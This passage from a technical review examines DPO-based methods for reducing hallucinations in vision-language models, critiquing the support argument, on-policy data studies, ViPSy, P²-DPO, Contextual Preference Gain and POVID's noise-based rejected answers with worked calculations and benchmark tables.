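| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6% | 13.0% | 12.8% | 16.3% |

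DPO alone reduced hallucinations considerably, even though GPT-4V or another model had written the chosen answers. Fine-tuning the model before DPO roughly halved the hallucinations that remained after DPO alone. With this added step, the 7B model's descriptions covered 47.9 percent of the annotated objects in AMBER, compared with 48.0 percent after DPO alone, so the further reduction did not come from mentioning less. The original model covered 51.6 percent.

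The 7B model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench fell from 61 to 45 percent, while RLAIF-V, with 16,000 samples, reached 38 percent. Accuracy on the hardest POPE questions dropped from 84.9 to 82.6 percent because the model answered "yes" less often.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of making the answers on-policy, because the fine-tuned model was also trained for two more epochs on accurate answers. A useful control would be to fine-tune on equally accurate answers about other images before running the same DPO.

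GPT-4V's mistakes also enter the training data. Yang and colleagues highlight hallucinations in its feedback on a picture of a man playing a video game, but they don't report how often such errors occur. An error in a revised answer harms the model twice, because the model first learns to imitate the answer and then to prefer it.

### The support argument

Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why DPO should fail on off-policy chosen answers. If the reference model gives an answer zero probability and the trained model gives it any, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is infinite. They conclude that DPO can never teach the model such an answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in *P²-DPO*.

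Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, using the exact solution of the RLHF objective. In that solution, each answer's probability under the reference model is multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward. If this factor has an upper limit, an answer with almost no probability under the reference model will still have almost none after training.

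The statement about infinite divergence is correct, but its condition never holds for language models. The softmax function, which converts a model's raw scores into token probabilities, gives every token a probability above zero, so every answer is in the support of both models.

The penalty for a very improbable answer is large but finite. If training raises an answer's probability from $q$ to $p$ and keeps the other answers in the same proportions, the divergence is

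$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

For $q = 10^{-20}$ and $p = 0.5$, the KL divergence is about 22.3, which gives a penalty of 2.2 units of reward at $\beta = 0.1$. If all other answers are equally good, the best model gives this answer a probability of one half when its reward is 4.6 higher than theirs. In the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 4.6 means that a judge prefers the answer 99 percent of the time, which is a strong but possible preference. The limit on the factor in Yu and colleagues' argument is also high at this $\beta$, since a reward difference of 5 allows a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

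The weight on a preference pair starts at 0.5 even when the reference probability of the chosen answer is close to zero, because the implicit reward depends on a ratio of probabilities, not on their size. This contradicts a further argument by Zhang and colleagues that the gradient vanishes because, as the reference probability approaches zero, the chosen answer's implicit reward goes to infinity and the weight goes to zero.

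Yang and colleagues accept this starting value but expect the weight to collapse after a single step. If the rejected answer's probability stays the same, the weight is

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + \big(\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,q)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid m,q)\big)^{\beta}}$$

For a chosen answer that starts at $10^{-20}$, with $\beta = 0.1$, it falls gradually:

| Probability of the chosen answer | Implicit reward | Weight |
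|---|---|---|
| $10^{-20}$ | 0 | 0.50 |
| $10^{-15}$ | 1.15 | 0.24 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 2.30 | 0.09 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 3.45 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 0.01 |

A weaker version of the argument is still correct. When the weight has fallen to 0.09, the chosen answer still has a probability of only one in ten billion, so a pair can lose most of its weight in DPO long before the model would write the chosen answer. But this is also true of long answers that the model wrote itself, so it doesn't distinguish on-policy from off-policy answers.

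In the formulas that Yan and colleagues derive for text-only models, the pair's influence fades instead because training has already made the rejected answer less probable, which can happen whoever wrote the chosen answer. As the probability $\pi_l$ of the rejected answer approaches zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen answer's probability shrinks in proportion to $\pi_l^{\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rejected answer must become ten billion times less probable for the derivative to shrink tenfold.

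Yu and colleagues also present a proof about single tokens. It states that when training raises the probability of one correct token, the gap between the most likely hallucinated token and any *other* correct token can't shrink. Suppose a picture shows two dogs, and the model gives the next word these probabilities before and after one small training step on "two":

| Next word | Before | After |
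|---|---|---|
| "four" (hallucinated) | 60.0% | 57.3% |
| "two" (the training answer) | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| "several" (also acceptable) | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The gap between "four" and "several" shrinks from 50.0 to 47.3 points, so the published inequality is wrong. The last step of the proof subtracts a nonnegative quantity from the gap but concludes that the gap stays the same or grows. The weaker claim that "several" will not overtake "four" does hold if the steps are small enough. But the proof leaves out "two", the token that training targets, which can overtake "four".

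The proof also assumes that the model is trained by ordinary imitation, without a rejected answer, and that only its last layer changes. None of the proof's steps depend on who wrote the training answer, so the evidence for on-policy data comes from experiments.

### Sorting the model's own answers with a classifier

Yu and colleagues sample several answers from the model and use a trained classifier to decide which ones contain hallucinations. They build the classifier first:

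1. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers questions from POVID, whose chosen answers serve as the correct ones.
2. DeepSeek-V3, which can't see images, receives the question, both answers and the image's COCO object labels. It rates LLaVA's answer from 0 to 6, where 0 to 2 means that it contains a hallucination.
3. Qwen2-VL-7B learns from 8,400 of these verdicts to estimate the probability that an answer contains a hallucination. It sees the image, the question, the correct answer and the answer to be judged.

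They then train LLaVA in two rounds. The first round pairs a correct answer from existing data with a hallucinated answer from the model, so the chosen answer is off-policy. In the second round, the model writes five answers to each question. The answer with the lowest estimated probability of hallucination becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the highest becomes the rejected one. They drop the question if all five probabilities are on the same side of 50 percent.

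The second round also changes the DPO loss to give more weight to pairs on which the model is uncertain. A pair has a weight of 1 when its margin is zero, and the weight falls towards 0.5 as the margin grows in either direction. This limits the influence of pairs the model has already learned and of pairs whose labels may be wrong.

For the 7B model, the first round lowered the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 55.0 to 48.7 percent, and the second lowered it to 12.3 percent. On MMHal-Bench, the rate fell from 61 to 50 percent after the first round and to 30 percent after the second.

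To test the value of on-policy answers, Yu and colleagues repeated the second round without the extra weights and replaced only the chosen answers with correct answers from the datasets:

| Second round for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy chosen answers | 13.7% | 34% |
| Chosen answers from the datasets | 24.3% | 48% |
| On-policy, keeping the questions that the filter drops | 19.0% | 65% |

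This is good evidence that on-policy chosen answers help, but the low probability of off-policy answers may not be the reason. When only the chosen answers are replaced, the chosen and rejected answers come from different sources, so the model can learn to tell them apart by style.

Yu and colleagues overstate the classifier's reliability when they say it guarantees clean chosen answers. It agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on 90 percent of held-out examples, but DeepSeek-V3 judged those examples using only the COCO labels and POVID's answers. If DeepSeek-V3 marked true details as wrong when these texts omitted them, the classifier may have learned the same error, and measuring their agreement would not detect it. Choosing the most extreme of five scores avoids many borderline cases but does not prevent mistakes the classifier makes with high confidence.

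The filter also removes questions where the model makes the same mistake in all five answers, so the second round doesn't train it on its most persistent errors.

### ViPSy: sampling answers with a visual cue

Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, try to make the model's own answers more accurate before anyone ranks them. Their method, ViPSy, works as follows:

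1. The model in training writes several captions for an image.
2. Stable Diffusion 3.5 draws a new picture from each caption.
3. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which serves as the judge, compares each new picture with the original and notes the objects they share. It then combines these notes into one text, the visual cue.
4. The model describes the original image eight times with the cue in its prompt.
5. The judge picks the description that fits the image best and the one that fits it worst.
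6. DPO trains the model on this pair with the original prompt and image, leaving out the cue.

In one example, the picture shows a single bicycle on the left. The chosen description places it correctly, while the rejected one puts it on the right and adds a second bicycle. The model wrote both with the same cue, so the cue doesn't prevent errors.

The model wrote these answers with the cue, but the cue is absent during DPO, so they are only loosely on-policy. The model might give them a lower probability when the cue is absent. This difference is intentional, since it lets the model learn to write such answers without the cue.

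For LLaVA-1.5-7B, ViPSy reduced the hallucination rate from 51.3 to 4.0 percent on Object HalBench and from 36.8 to 9.6 percent on AMBER. Nam and Jeong's scores are hard to compare with those in other work. Nam and Jeong reported 8.6 percent for OPA-DPO on Object HalBench, while Yang and colleagues reported 13.0 percent.

Their experiments on the source of the answers use the average of five hallucination scores from these two benchmarks, where lower is better:

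| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2 |
| ViPSy | 3.7 |
| Without the cue | 7.1 |
| Descriptions by Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.2 |
| Descriptions by GPT-5 mini | 15.6 |
| Descriptions by Qwen3-VL-30B | 16.0 |

This is a cleaner test of authorship than the one by Yu and colleagues because a single model wrote both answers in each pair, so differences in style between models can't reveal which answer is preferred. Answers from stronger models still helped, but much less than LLaVA's own. But the test doesn't show whether the preferred or the rejected answers account for this difference. Stronger models probably make fewer mistakes and different ones, so training on their worst descriptions may do little to correct LLaVA's own errors.

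The benefit was much smaller for newer models. The average score fell from 9.5 to 8.2 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 8.7 to 6.8 for InternVL3.5-8B.

Two other judges were consistent with Qwen2.5-VL-72B: Qwen3-VL-30B agreed with 98.4 percent of its selections and GPT-5 mini with 95.8 percent. This doesn't show that the selections are accurate, because all three models may miss the same errors. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also helps write the cue. If it mistakes a shadow for a dog, it can put the dog in the cue and later reward a description that mentions it.

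### P²-DPO: pairs without a judge

Zhang and colleagues use no judge. In P²-DPO, short for Perceptual Processing DPO, the model writes both answers, and the label depends on the conditions under which it wrote them. The method builds two kinds of pairs from RLHF-V's images and questions:

- **Close-up pairs.** The model's attention, a measure of which parts of the image influence its answer, picks out a region. For the chosen answer, the model receives the whole image plus an enlarged view of that region. For the rejected answer, it receives the image with the region partly erased.
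- **Noise pairs.** The model writes the rejected answer from an image with added noise. For the chosen answer, it uses the clean image, and a decoding rule favors tokens that are more probable with the clean image than with the noisy one. DPO then trains the model on both answers with the noisy image as input.

A filter removes pairs with unnatural text and pairs whose log probabilities under the reference model differ too much or too little, but it doesn't check either answer against the image. If the model misreads the enlarged region, the chosen answer is false. If the erased region had nothing to do with the question, both answers may be equally good. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often either happens.

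They also compared how strongly the base model already prefers the chosen answers in different datasets. The average was −58.5 for RLHF-V's human corrections, 12.4 for the close-up pairs and 45.6 for the noise pairs. They take the negative value as a sign that off-policy pairs are hard to learn. Part of the difference probably comes from their filter, which selects pairs by a closely related quantity. A negative value is also not necessarily a defect, because the model can learn the most from pairs it ranks incorrectly.

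The table compares P²-DPO with ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's human corrections:

| Model and training | AMBER descriptions with hallucinations | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 1.97 |
| With DPO on human corrections | 34.5% | 2.08 |
| With P²-DPO | 26.7% | 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.0% | 3.47 |
| With DPO on human corrections | 29.3% | 3.63 |
| With P²-DPO | 24.9% | 3.94 |

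P²-DPO also adds a term to the loss that rewards the model for making the chosen answer more probable with the enlarged view than with the partly erased image. In separate experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the full method gave an AMBER rate of 29.3 percent instead of 26.7, and removing this term raised the rate to 33.1 percent. That is close to the 34.5 percent from human corrections, so much of the advantage on AMBER seems to come from the added term rather than from training on the model's own answers.

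## How DPO can succeed while ignoring the image

Unlike P²-DPO, ordinary DPO has no loss term that rewards the model for using the image. The loss falls whenever the margin grows, whether because of the image or the wording of the answers.

### Splitting the implicit reward

To separate the two causes, compare the probability of an answer when the model receives the image, $\pi(y \mid m,q)$, with its probability when the model receives only the question, $\pi(y \mid q)$. The implicit reward then splits into two parts:

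$$\hat r(m,q,y) = \underbrace{\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)}}_{\text{text part}} + \underbrace{\beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid q)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid q)}\right]}_{\text{image part}}$$

The text part depends only on the question and the answer. The image part measures how much training has changed the image's effect on the answer's log probability. If the image raises that log probability by 3 in the reference model and by 5 in the trained model, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the image part is $0.1 \times (5 - 3) = 0.2$.

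*PEA-DPO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the trained model's preference in a similar way but leaves out the reference model, so its split also includes preferences the model had before DPO. The split above covers only what training changed, which is what the DPO loss acts on.

A model can still use the picture when the image part is zero. Suppose a model mentions a fork in 90 percent of its descriptions of meals with a fork and in 50 percent of its descriptions of meals without one. Training then divides the odds of mentioning a fork by four, whatever the picture shows, and the rates fall to 69 and 20 percent. The model hallucinates forks far less often, but it now leaves out 31 percent of the real ones instead of 10 percent. A visible fork raises the odds of mentioning one ninefold both before and after training, so training hasn't changed how the model uses the picture.

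"Ignoring the image" can therefore mean that the model learns nothing from the images during training, which can be tested by training without them. It can also mean that the trained model doesn't use the images when it answers, which can be tested by removing them at that point.

### How little the loss leaves for the image

The margin splits in the same way, so the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(M_{\text{text}} + M_{\text{image}})$$

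Only the sum matters. If the text part of the margin reaches 4, the loss is about 0.018 even when the image part is zero. The table shows how much the model could still gain by learning from the image:

| Text part of the margin | Loss with an image part of 0 | Weight on the pair | Fall in loss if the image part rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.078 |
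| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.011 |

At a text margin of 4, the pair pushes the model with less than 4 percent of its initial strength. A modest change in the model can produce this margin. With $\beta = 0.1$, the log ratios of the two answers must differ by 40. If each answer has 100 tokens, this happens when the typical token becomes 22 percent more probable in the chosen answer and 18 percent less probable in the rejected one.

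This argument is strongest when the wording almost always identifies the chosen answer. The text-only reward models of Li, Wen and colleagues identified the chosen answer in 99.5 percent of POVID's test pairs but only about 85 percent of VLFeedback's. In a simplified case, the wording favors one answer equally strongly in every pair, and that answer is the chosen one in 85 percent of pairs. The text margin that minimizes the average loss is then 1.7 in those pairs and −1.7 in the rest. The average loss is still 0.42, and the average weight is 0.255, about half its initial value. At 99.5 percent, the average weight would fall to 0.01.

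So a model trained on VLFeedback can still lower its loss by learning from the images, unless it memorizes the pairs whose wording misleads it. It could memorize them, because DPO training often makes several passes over the same data.

### Training with the images removed

In *MDPO*, Wang and colleagues tested whether the images contribute anything to DPO training. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open vision-language model, on 10,000 pairs from VLFeedback whose questions came from LLaVA-Instruct. They then repeated the training with every image removed. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly higher.

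GPT-4V had ranked these pairs, and nobody had inserted errors into them. The problem is therefore not confined to text corruption.

However, ordinary DPO had achieved little on this benchmark, so there was not much for the images to contribute:

| Model | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations | Object HalBench answers with an absent object | AMBER descriptions with hallucinations | AMBER objects covered |
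|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% | 64.9% | 75.6% |
| With DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% | 34.7% | 51.8% |
| With DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

Bunny's score rose by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 6. MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so a gain of this size could be chance. The score on questions about the environment in the picture rose from 2.25 to 4.25, which accounts for more than the whole gain, while the scores for comparisons and attributes fell. The images made no measurable difference on this test, but the benefits of DPO were too small to measure reliably, so the experiment can't show that text alone produces them.

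Wang and colleagues also found that training Bunny on more pairs with ordinary DPO didn't improve its results. They attribute this to the model ignoring the images, but noisy labels or training answers that Bunny would never generate itself could also explain it.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, DPO raised the share of MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations from 57 to 65 percent, a difference of about eight answers. Scores on the other two benchmarks improved or stayed the same. On AMBER, the model covered more of the annotated objects, and the share of its descriptions with hallucinations did not rise. A general preference for objects that photographs usually contain could explain this, and a model can learn this preference without looking at any pictures. The AMBER result can't be explained by a general reluctance to name objects, as in the fork example.

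Wang and colleagues go further and suggest that DPO may make a model more likely to ignore the picture when it answers. In their examples, Bunny accepts a question's false claim about the picture after DPO. But Bunny did this even more before DPO. Ordinary DPO raised its score on questions with false premises from 0.83 to 1.50. These results are better evidence that the model learned little from the images during DPO than that DPO weakened its use of them.

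### The same test with another training method

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL, where training had a much larger effect. The study used GRPO rather than DPO. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to a question, and training favors the answers that earn more reward than the others. In this study, a program rewarded correct answers in the required format.

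They trained the 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems under four conditions. Before training, it solved 17.5 percent of the test problems with the images and 6.8 percent without them. The table shows the gains in percentage points:

| Input during training | Gain with images in the test | Gain without images in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and real image | 23.8 | 3.6 |
| Problem and text derived from the image | 17.1 | 3.7 |
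| Problem alone | 13.7 | 4.4 |
| Problem and a plain gray picture | 12.5 | 3.2 |

Training without any visual information produced more than half of the gain from ordinary training. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray images produced 78 percent of that gain (95 percent confidence interval, 64 to 92 percent). Yet the gains nearly disappeared when Ye and colleagues removed the images from the test. The models needed the images to answer, but they read them with the visual ability they had before this training, combined with something they learned from text.

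The result was different for a task that can't be solved from text alone. Ye and colleagues drew plots with labelled points and asked for details such as the horizontal position of the lowest point. Without the image, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 0.3 percent of these questions correctly. Training with the plots raised its accuracy on new plots of 20 points from 42.5 to 87.5 percent. In a comparison after 30 training steps, the model reached 74.0 percent with real plots, while training with gray pictures produced almost no gain in any of four runs.

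Another experiment closely resembles the case of a preference pair with a text-only cue. Ye and colleagues kept the plots, the reward and the amount of training the same but added a caption that answered the question, so the model could earn the reward without reading the plots. The gain shrank by nearly two thirds.

A higher benchmark score can accompany a loss of visual skill. In two longer runs on the geometry problems, in which the vision encoder was also trainable, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 17.5 percent to 43.6 and 45.3 percent. Ye and colleagues also tested the model on pairs of plots in which the same named point had different coordinates. The share of pairs in which it read both points correctly fell from 45.5 percent to 40.7 and 41.3 percent.

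These experiments don't replicate the DPO result, since GRPO has no fixed chosen and rejected answers whose wording could reveal the label. They are still relevant to whether the loss or the data is at fault. Wang and colleagues mainly blame the DPO objective, and *Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) traces the neglect of images to DPO's origin as a method for text-only models. But the DPO loss includes the image as an input, and a model can't lower the loss much without using the image if the wording gives no hint of the label. Ye and colleagues got the model to learn from the images by changing what it had to do to earn the reward, while keeping the same learning method. Better pairs might therefore solve much of the problem without a new loss, although their results can't establish this for DPO.

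### Contextual Preference Gain

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, propose a way to measure how much a piece of information contributes to the preference that DPO teaches. Let $x$ be the full input and $x'$ the same input with some information removed, and let $M$ be the DPO margin. The Contextual Preference Gain (CPG) is

$$\mathrm{CPG}(x,x') = M(x) - M(x')$$

If $x'$ lacks the image, CPG is exactly the image part of the margin. In Ko and colleagues' main experiments, however, $x'$ lacks a caption instead. They use the SENTINEL dataset, in which each item has an image, a question, a caption without hallucinations, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The model receives the image both with and without the caption, so the test measures how much the caption adds to the image.

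Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and RDPO. SimPO scores answers by their average log probability per token and needs no reference model, while RDPO adjusts the reward for length. After each run, they computed CPG for 2,000 training examples. The values clustered near zero for all three methods, and they conclude that the learned preferences do not depend on the context.

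A CPG near zero can have other explanations. The caption describes things that are in the picture, so a model that read the picture perfectly would gain nothing from the caption. CPG also measures change from the reference model. Ko and colleagues show in their appendix that it equals $\beta$ times the caption's effect on the trained model's preference, minus $\beta$ times its effect on the reference model's. CPG is therefore zero for every pair at the start of training, when the two models are identical, however well the model uses captions. If it stays there, DPO hasn't strengthened the caption's influence, but the model may still rely on the caption as much as before.

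The stronger argument for CPG is that, across several models, those with a higher CPG hallucinated less on both Object HalBench and AMBER. This correlation could arise because training that raises CPG also improves the model in other ways. Training a model directly for a higher CPG is a better test of whether CPG itself matters.

### Context-Calibrated DPO

Ko and colleagues do this with Context-Calibrated DPO, or C²-DPO, which adds two terms to the loss:

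$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(M(x)) - \lambda_c \log\sigma(\mathrm{CPG}(x,x')) - \lambda_u \log\sigma(M(x'))$$

The first term is ordinary DPO with the caption. The second rewards a larger margin with the caption than without it. The model could satisfy the second term by making its preference worse when the caption is missing, so the third term applies DPO to the input without the caption. The coefficients $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ are 0.3 and 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and 0.5 and 0.3 for Qwen2-VL-2B.

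Suppose the margin is 3.0 with the caption and 2.9 without it. Ordinary DPO gives this pair a weight of 0.047 because the model already ranks the answers correctly. CPG is 0.1, so the second term has a weight of 0.475 before multiplication by $\lambda_c$. The second term therefore still trains the model to use the caption when the ordinary loss has little effect.

The table gives the percentage of Object HalBench answers that name an absent object, followed by the AMBER hallucination rate:

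| Training | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 / 35.5 | 16.1 / 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 27.4 / 25.5 | 6.0 / 39.9 |
| DPO with captions | 5.9 / 14.9 | 2.5 / 17.5 |
| DPO with captions and the CPG term | 5.9 / 15.0 | 3.5 / 18.6 |
| DPO with captions and the no-caption term | 7.1 / 15.9 | 3.3 / 22.5 |
| C²-DPO, with both terms | 4.8 / 13.8 | 1.6 / 16.1 |

The captions account for most of the improvement over ordinary DPO. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding them lowered the Object HalBench rate from 27.4 to 5.9 percent, and the two new terms lowered it by only another 1.1 points. Ko and colleagues emphasize a 36 percent relative reduction for Qwen2-VL-2B, from 2.5 to 1.6 percent, but this is a difference of about three answers on the benchmark's usual 300 instances.

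The CPG term alone didn't help LLaVA-1.5-7B and made Qwen2-VL-2B slightly worse, which weakens the case that a higher CPG by itself reduces hallucination. Ko and colleagues could reply that without the third term, the model may raise CPG by weakening its preference when the caption is missing, which doesn't help. Their results do show that combining the two terms works better than using either alone.

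The combination also helps with methods other than DPO, lowering Qwen2-VL-2B's AMBER hallucination rate from 17.8 to 14.4 percent with SimPO and from 38.7 to 29.0 percent with RDPO. It improved a text-only model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, when Ko and colleagues removed the question instead of a caption. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of following instructions, rose from 24.1 to 25.9 percent. The benefit may therefore not be specific to vision.

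In another experiment, more relevant to whether DPO uses the image, Ko and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-2B with an $x'$ that included the caption but not the image. On Object HalBench, this worked as well as removing the caption. On AMBER, the hallucination rate was 18.2 percent, worse than the 17.5 percent for DPO with captions. Adding noise to the image instead of removing it gave 18.1 percent. They suggest that degrading the image removes the evidence the answers should rest on. The third term may also contribute, because without the image it trains the model to prefer the chosen answer from text alone.

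### Evidence that DPO does reach the image

Some results suggest that models do learn from images during DPO. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). DPO performed better, especially on tasks that depend on visual detail, and it made the vision encoder's features stronger and more localized. There would be little reason to expect better visual features if training had used only the wording of the answers. But the comparison favors DPO because DPO learns from rejected answers, which SFT doesn't use. It also doesn't show how much of the gain DPO would have achieved without the images.

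POVID's results are harder to explain. The wording of its answers almost perfectly reveals which one was chosen, yet after training on its altered answers alone, LLaVA-1.5-7B named objects that weren't in the image in far fewer of its captions. The fork example shows that this can happen without learning from images, if the model names likely objects less often. Measuring how many objects that are in the image the captions still mention would help test this explanation.

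Zhou and colleagues offer attention maps as evidence that POVID does more. When a model writes a token, its attention weights control how much information it takes from each earlier token, including the image tokens. Zhou and colleagues compared these weights in LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after POVID training, using one image description and one question as test cases. The original model gave much of its attention to the text, and the trained model gave more to the image.

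The maps cover only two examples, which can't establish a general change. They also come from the full version of POVID, which trains on noisy images as well as altered answers, so they don't show what the altered answers did alone.

A larger sample of attention maps would still leave a gap between attention and use. Attention is the only route from the image tokens to the answer, so if a model gave them no weight in any layer, its answer couldn't depend on the picture. The reverse doesn't follow, for several reasons:

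- **Attention without information.** *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration* (2025) found that for an entirely black picture, fewer than 10 percent of the image tokens accounted for more than half of the total relevance score. A model can concentrate on image tokens that contain nothing useful.
- **Indirect routes.** Text tokens absorb information from the image as they pass through the layers. Attention to a word in a late layer may therefore be an indirect use of the picture, which a map of a single layer can't reveal.
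- **Looking without using.** *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that models often attend to the right region and still answer incorrectly. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details of altered flags and three-legged animals, and attributes mistakes on such pictures to what models have memorized about the usual versions.

*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B and found almost no correlation between the pattern of attention over the picture and whether the answer was correct. The models still needed attention to extract visual information.

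Changing or removing the picture is a more direct test of whether a trained model uses it. *Lightweight Adaptation of General-Purpose VLMs for Multispectral and SAR Image Understanding* (2026) ran this test on a model for satellite and radar images. Annotators judged 89.3 percent of the DPO-trained model's outputs physically plausible when it had the images and 32.1 percent when it didn't. The model clearly used the images. But the version DPO started from, trained only by imitation, had the same two rates, so on this measure DPO did not change how much the model used the images.

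## Rejected answers written with the image blurred, masked or replaced

When an image is degraded or hidden, a vision-language model still answers questions about it, but tends to rely on patterns learned from text. Several methods alter the image this way on purpose and use the model's answer as the rejected one in a preference pair for the intact image. The chosen answer usually comes from an existing dataset.

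This method doesn't need an outside model to invent errors. The rejected answers are also closer to on-policy than GPT-4V's insertions, since the model in training writes them. But the preference label is correct only if the altered image leads to a worse answer, and it doesn't always.

### POVID's second stage

After training LLaVA-1.5-7B on GPT-4V's altered answers, Zhou and colleagues add a second stage that uses diffusion noise, which is random variation added to the pixels in many small steps. After $k$ steps, the image $m$ becomes

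$$m_k = \sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\; m + \sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution and $\bar\xi_k$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $k$ grows. They use 500 steps. Under the noise schedule that Amirloo and colleagues took from POVID's published code, the result is about 0.86 times the original image plus 0.50 times the noise. At 300 steps, the factors are 0.98 and 0.19.

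In one example, a picture shows a knife and a plate, and the model continues a sentence that has just mentioned the knife. With some noise added to the picture, "fork" becomes more probable than "plate", probably because forks and knives often appear together in the training data. With much more noise, the most probable word is "pixel". Zhou and colleagues want a noise level at which a person can still recognize the picture easily but "fork" is already more probable than "plate".

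The model doesn't write the rejected answer freely. At each position $i$, it receives the noisy image, the question and the *chosen* answer up to that position, and the method takes the most probable next token:

$$y^n_i = \arg\max_v \; \pi_\theta(v \mid m_k, q, y_{w,<i})$$

The model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of the chosen answer, rather than from its own earlier predictions. Most tokens in the rejected answer therefore match the chosen one, and the two differ mainly where the noise changes the prediction. The model generates new rejected answers during training, so they reflect its current behavior.

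The second stage lasts one epoch and uses both kinds of rejected answer. Write $\ell(y \mid m)$ for the log ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of $y$. The published loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\alpha\,\ell(y_w \mid m) - \beta_1\,\ell(y^t \mid m) - \beta_2\,\ell(y^n \mid m_k)\big)$$

Here $y^t$ is GPT-4V's altered answer, $y^n$ is the answer from the noisy image, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are fixed weights. The last term scores $y^n$ with the noisy image, so the loss directly makes "fork" less probable for the noisy image and only indirectly for the clear one. The term $\beta \log Z(m,q)$ also no longer cancels, because it cancels only when both sides of the comparison use the same image.

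Combining both rejected answers in one margin also means that a large margin over one can reduce what the model learns from the other. Suppose they count equally, and the chosen answer has a margin of 6 over GPT-4V's answer and 0 over the noise answer. The combined margin is 3, which gives a weight of 0.047, so the model learns little from either. With separate losses, the pair containing the noise answer would have a weight of 0.5. Large margins over GPT-4V's answers are likely, because their wording almost always distinguishes them from the chosen answers.

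POVID's code avoids this. According to Amirloo and colleagues, it computes an ordinary DPO loss for each rejected answer and averages the two, and in their version of the formula both losses use the intact image. The published results probably come from the code and not from the published formula:

| Rejected answers for LLaVA-1.5-7B | Captions with an absent object | POPE | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
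| None | 66.8% | 85.90 | 2.42 |
| GPT-4V's altered answers | 39.6% | 86.04 | 2.65 |
| Answers from noisy images | 50.4% | 85.19 | 2.54 |
| Both | 31.8% | 86.90 | 2.69 |

Rejected answers generated from distorted images helped on their own, though less than GPT-4V's, and combining the two worked best. Zhou and colleagues say that image distortion improved every benchmark, but POPE fell slightly when they used it alone. The combined run also seems to include one more epoch of training than the run with GPT-4V's answers. Training for an extra epoch on GPT-4V's answers alone would show how much of the combined run's additional improvement comes from the distortion.

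### Why token-by-token generation produces nonsense

Amirloo and colleagues found that many of POVID's noise answers make no sense. POVID generates each token as a continuation of the chosen answer, not of the rejected answer's own earlier tokens, so neighboring pieces may not fit together. For a question about the names on a street sign, the correct answer was "Telegraph Hill" and "Greenwich Road", but 500 steps of noise produced "1chn Avenue" and "Bwich Street". The noise had changed the first part of "Greenwich", but the next part still followed the original word. For a blue and red airplane, the result was "The imageliner in the image is not. white."

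They argue that the model already gives such text a low probability, which limits what DPO can teach it. A low starting probability doesn't itself weaken the DPO gradient, but making "Bwich Street" even less probable does nothing to prevent the errors the model would actually write.

### Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling

Amirloo and colleagues propose a replacement, Bias-Driven Hallucination Sampling (BDHS). It hides parts of the image inside the model and lets the model finish whole sentences:

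1. **Masking.** A program hides each image token from the language model with a probability of 99 percent. With the maximum of 2,880 image tokens in LLaVA-1.6, also known as LLaVA-NeXT, about 29 would remain.
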